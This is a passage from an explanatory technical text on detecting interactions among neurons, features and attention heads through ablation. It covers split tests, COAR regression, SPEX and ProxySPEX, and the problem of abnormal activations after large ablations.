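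A random split separates any given pair half of the time and any given triple three quarters of the time. If P₂ is the sum of all pair interactions in the circuit, P₃ the sum of all third-order terms, and so on, the average over many splits is about ½P₂ + ¾P₃ + ⅞P₄ + … This mixes the orders together. Ablating random shares of the circuit can separate them. If P₁ is the sum of the single effects, ablating a random share p lowers F on average by

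pP₁ + p²P₂ + p³P₃ + …

If effects are additive, the average effect of a group increases in a straight line with p, the fraction of the neurons in the group. For the 1,000 neurons, the average effect is 1.6 at a quarter, 3.75 at a half, 6.6 at three quarters and 10.0 for the whole circuit. A straight line to 10.0 would pass through 2.5, 5.0 and 7.5 at the first three fractions.

### What a split leaves unknown

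A clear interaction between the halves proves that some neurons in A interact with some in B, but it doesn't identify them. Splitting further helps only for a while, because the number of pairs between two groups falls with the square of their size:

| Neurons in each group | Pairs between the groups | Interaction | Relative to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 250 | 62,500 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
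| 125 | 15,625 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

If a few strong pairs caused the whole interaction, repeatedly halving the groups would find them. But if weak interactions are spread over the whole circuit, four runs can't detect an interaction between groups of fewer than about 200 neurons.

Interactions can also cancel. If their signs were random, the interactions of the 250,000 pairs would typically sum to only 0.005. This doesn't hurt predictions of the effect of ablating the whole circuit, since the interactions nearly cancel there too. Cancellation is more of a problem in a circuit made of two blocks of 500 neurons, with an interaction of +0.00001 for each pair inside a block and −0.00001 for each pair between blocks. Nearly every random split of this circuit gives an interaction close to zero, but splitting it along the block boundary gives −2.5.

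Researchers should therefore use both random splits and splits based on what they already know about the neurons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues in effect made a split of the second kind when they compared the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit with the other 118. The interaction was −2.52 logits (95% confidence interval ±0.08). Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the interaction did not come from a few odd prompts. For neurons, a natural split is by layer. Liu and colleagues found their largest pair interactions between late layers that are close together, such as 34 and 35 in Qwen3-4B.

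### Regression on random ablations

A split test gives one number for a whole group. To score each component as well, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It has three steps:

1. Ablate a random subset containing a fixed share of the components and record F. Repeat this many thousands of times on the same input.
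2. Fit a linear model that predicts F as a constant b plus the sum of the scores of all components still intact.
3. Draw new random subsets and correlate the predictions with the measured values of F.

Every run gives information about every neuron, so the errors average out. Suppose we ablate each of the 1,000 weak neurons with probability p in each of m runs. The standard error of a score is then about σ/√(mp(1 − p)), where σ is the error in F. With 20,000 runs and p = ½, the standard error is 0.0014 logits. If we instead used the 20,000 runs to ablate one neuron at a time, with 20 runs for each, it would be about 0.022, which is far too large to detect an effect of 0.005.

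Shah and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. Their output score was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, and they ablated a component by setting its weights to zero. They also tried two language models.

| Model | Components | Share ablated | Runs per input | Correlation on new subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
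| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

The largest set of components was 82,944 rows of weight matrices in a vision transformer, with 200,000 runs per image. In the language models, the weight vectors came from both attention and MLP blocks, so the results don't isolate MLP neurons. In two smaller image classifiers, the components were neurons, and the correlation was 0.85 for a one-layer network with 3,072 neurons and 0.65 for a vision transformer with 31,728.

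In ResNet-50, scores from single ablations reached a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. Conductance, the version of integrated gradients for hidden neurons, did poorly in all three main image experiments. COAR used more runs than single ablation, but this doesn't fully explain its advantage. It still did better in ResNet-50 with a fifth of the data. That was 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 needed to ablate each filter once. If effects were additive and measurements exact, single ablations would perfectly predict the effect of ablating any subset, so the low correlation must come from interactions, measurement error on very small effects, or both.

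COAR's own predictions have a correlation of 0.65 with the measured values of F, so its linear model accounts for only about 42% of the variation. The rest could come from interactions or from having too few runs to estimate 22,720 scores accurately.

Summed scores can still be good enough to pick an effective group even when the effects aren't exactly additive. Shah and colleagues used the scores to pick eight filters in ResNet-50 whose removal cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, without lowering overall accuracy. The method may need too many runs to be practical for whole language models, though. At the lowest ratio of runs to components in the main experiments, about 2.4, scoring the 350,208 MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B would take some 840,000 runs for each prompt.

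### Why a good linear fit is compatible with interactions

The fitted scores differ from single effects. If each neuron is absent with probability p, the best linear fit gives neuron i the average of its effect over all the random backgrounds:

score(i) = Δ(i) + p × (sum of i's pair interactions) + p² × (sum of its third-order terms) + …

The fit therefore absorbs the average interaction into the scores. For the 1,000 weak neurons, the results would be:

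| Share ablated in each run | Score of each neuron | Predicted effect of ablating all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0055 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 8.7 |
| 90% | 0.0140 | 9.9 |

The true values are 0.005 and 10.0. The linear model explains more than 99.9% of the variation in F at each of these shares, leaving aside measurement noise. At 5%, nearly all runs ablate between 35 and 65 neurons, and a curve is nearly straight over such a short range. That line misses almost half of the effect when it is extended to the whole circuit.

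Another limitation of COAR is that it ablates the same number of components in every run. We could add a constant to every score and lower b to compensate without changing any prediction. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a shared constant, and a correlation over subsets of one size can't detect an error in that constant.

Changing the ablated share is more informative. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-18 with 10% ablated and tested them at 12.5% and 15%, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.68. In ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% predicted small ablations better, and scores fitted at 10% predicted large ones better. If the model were purely additive, the scores would not depend on the share, apart from estimation error. The drop in correlation is modest, but each correlation compares only subsets of equal size, so an overall shift like the one in the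 table would not affect it.

The share of neurons ablated, p, also affects how well the method can find redundant neurons. If three neurons are perfect substitutes, ablating any one of them alone doesn't change F. If ablating all three lowers F by 1 logit, the regression gives each a score of p², the probability that the other two are already ablated. This score is 0.25 when half the neurons are ablated, but only 0.0025 when 5% are.

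### Measuring what the linear fit leaves out

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured the part of F that a linear model can't explain. They ablated sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Like the outputs of neurons in one MLP layer, these features add up exactly at the point where they enter the model, so any interaction between them must arise later.

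For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They removed 384 random subsets, fitted a linear model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. Their measure is the share of the variation in F that the best linear model leaves unexplained. They prove that if each feature is present with probability ½, pair interactions account for this much of it:

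(1 / 16V) × sum over all pairs of (average interaction)²

where V is the variance of F over subsets and each average is over the states of the other features. Higher-order interactions make up the rest.

The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, although many values were small, such as about 2% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. In all 18 of the main model-and-task combinations, adding a term for each pair improved predictions of how unseen subsets rank, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of random third-order terms made the predictions worse in every case.

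Ma and colleagues also tested whether the choice of units matters. They replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of those features that had the same total and spanned the same space. For Mistral-7B on agreement, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%, and it was lower for the original features in all 18 combinations. Additivity therefore depends on how one divides an activation into parts, so these results don't carry over directly to neurons.

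Interactions were much stronger when the same researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B to change its answers to exam questions. A linear model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%.

A large group can have a small unexplained share without being additive, because the formula squares the interactions before adding them, so many small interactions barely raise the share. For the 1,000 weak neurons, the unexplained share at p = ½ is about 0.0001, but interactions account for half of the circuit's joint effect. With only 16 features, small interactions can add up to much less.

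### Recovering specific interactions

Sixteen features make only 120 pairs, few enough to give each its own term. Separate terms become impractical with hundreds of components, especially for interactions among three or more. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing every possible interaction by assuming that only a few are large. They developed their method, *SPEX*, for words in a prompt. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for instance, "never" and "fails" each look negative alone but are positive together.

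SPEX writes the output as a sum of Fourier coefficients:

f(S) = sum over all sets T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × c(T)

Here f(S) is the output with the inputs in S masked, and |S ∩ T| is the number of inputs that S and T share. When T is a pair, c(T) is minus a quarter of the pair's interaction, averaged over the states of all the other inputs.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and the runs give only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To find out which set T that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some inputs switched between masked and unmasked. Switching one input reverses the coefficient's sign if that input is in T and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Switching each input in turn would therefore identify the whole set, but SPEX needs far fewer repetitions because it uses an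 error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. It then subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the other bins, which may leave more bins with only one large coefficient.

This works for up to about 1,000 inputs, but it takes many runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 inputs. ProxySPEX reduces this number about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions usually contain smaller ones that are also large. For example, if A, B and C interact strongly, then A and B probably do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest.

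ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method that adds up many small decision trees, to the results of random masks. Trees are good at learning nested interactions of this kind. The method then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked. The trees did poorly in simulations that had interactions among five inputs but no smaller interactions.

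Redundant neurons do not necessarily break this second assumption. If three neurons are perfect substitutes, their Möbius expansion has only a third-order term. But the Fourier coefficients average over cases in which other neurons are already missing, so each single neuron and each pair has a coefficient as large as the triple's.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group they set 5,000 random subsets of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Collecting the data for one group took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

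Butler and colleagues then divided the squared Fourier coefficients into linear effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share from interactions was markedly higher in the deeper groups, mostly because of interactions within layers, even though each group has only 1,488 pairs of heads within a layer and 3,072 pairs across layers. When they used the fitted models to decide which heads to keep, ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on new questions than a linear model did.

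Two features of the set-up make it hard to tell how much the heads themselves interact. First, after removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining output to compensate, doubling it when half the heads were gone. Removing one head therefore increases the contribution of every other head in that layer, which creates interactions within layers. Second, they used accuracy as the output score, which can show interactions even when the logits are additive. Neither problem obviously explains why the share rises with depth, but repeating the experiment with logits and without rescaling would give a clearer result.

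### When there are too many small interactions

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. The circuit of 1,000 weak neurons is such a case, with 499,500 equally small pair coefficients. With the 256 bins Kang and colleagues used, each bin would contain about 1,950 coefficients, so none could stand out. Keeping only the 1,000 strongest pairs would not help either, because they would account for just 0.01 of the 5 logits that come from interactions. The fitted model could still predict random subsets almost perfectly, because the linear terms absorb nearly everything.

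A compromise is to divide the circuit into ten blocks of 100 neurons and run all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated blocks. Two blocks interact by 100 × 100 × 0.00001 = 0.1 logits. Each run contributes to the estimate for every pair of blocks, so the standard error is 4 × 0.1/√1,024 = 0.0125 logits. This would reliably show which blocks interact, but not which neurons inside them do.

Researchers have so far tested such methods mostly on units other than the MLP neurons of language models, such as sparse autoencoder features and whole MLP layers. In *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) studied MLP layers in seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They removed part of the computation in several layers at once and compared the increase in prediction error with the sum of the increases from each layer alone. The sum explained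 about 72% of the variation in the joint increase, though they point out that this correlation doesn't show that the two quantities are equal. The neuron studies described earlier, such as Yavuz's, covered groups of about a dozen neurons, which are small enough to test every subset.

### The objection from abnormal activations

Removing hundreds of neurons can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Interactions measured in that state may have nothing to do with how the model normally works.

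Suppose the effects of 1,000 neurons add up exactly until 40% of their total output is gone, and then the model breaks down and F drops from 10 to 0. Ablating either half of the circuit, or all of it, gives F = 0. The interaction between the halves is then 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, although the neurons don't interact at all under normal conditions.

This is a realistic concern. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 15% of the filters in their ResNets substantially reduced accuracy, although their vision transformer was more robust. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range, and mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which replacing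 part of an activation changed the output in this way, though other researchers dispute how often this happens.

Resampling activations from another prompt keeps each neuron's value within its normal range. Taking all the replacements from the same prompt is best, because values from different prompts might never occur together. Even then, the replacement values may be inconsistent with the rest of the model, which is still processing the original prompt. The interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads in GPT-2 small came from resampled activations, so an interaction this large can occur without zeroing activations.

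Partial doses address the objection more directly. They move the activations only a fraction λ of the way to their replacement values. If the curvature stays about the same, the curvature formula implies that the interaction between two groups is roughly proportional to λ², so dividing the measured interaction by λ² should give similar values at every dose. In the breakdown example, the interaction is zero at doses of 0.4 or below, which would show that the large ablation caused it.

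Small doses also make the interaction harder to detect. For the two halves of the weak circuit, a half dose reduces the interaction from 2.5 to about 0.63 logits, which is still three times the standard error. A quarter dose reduces it to 0.16, which would take about seven repetitions to detect.

The available results mostly fit this picture. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings. Mudarisov and colleagues found that prediction error rose almost linearly for small and moderate removals and became nonlinear only for the largest ones in several models. Shah and colleagues repeated COAR on ResNet-18, halving the components' activations instead of setting them to zero. The correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablated shares between 1% and 40%. The resulting scores also predicted the effects of full ablations, which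 suggests that the two types of ablation affected that network similarly.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who plans to permanently delete 500 neurons from a model needs to know how the model behaves in that abnormal state, and a full ablation measures this. But an interaction that disappears at small doses is not good evidence about how the intact model computes its answer.
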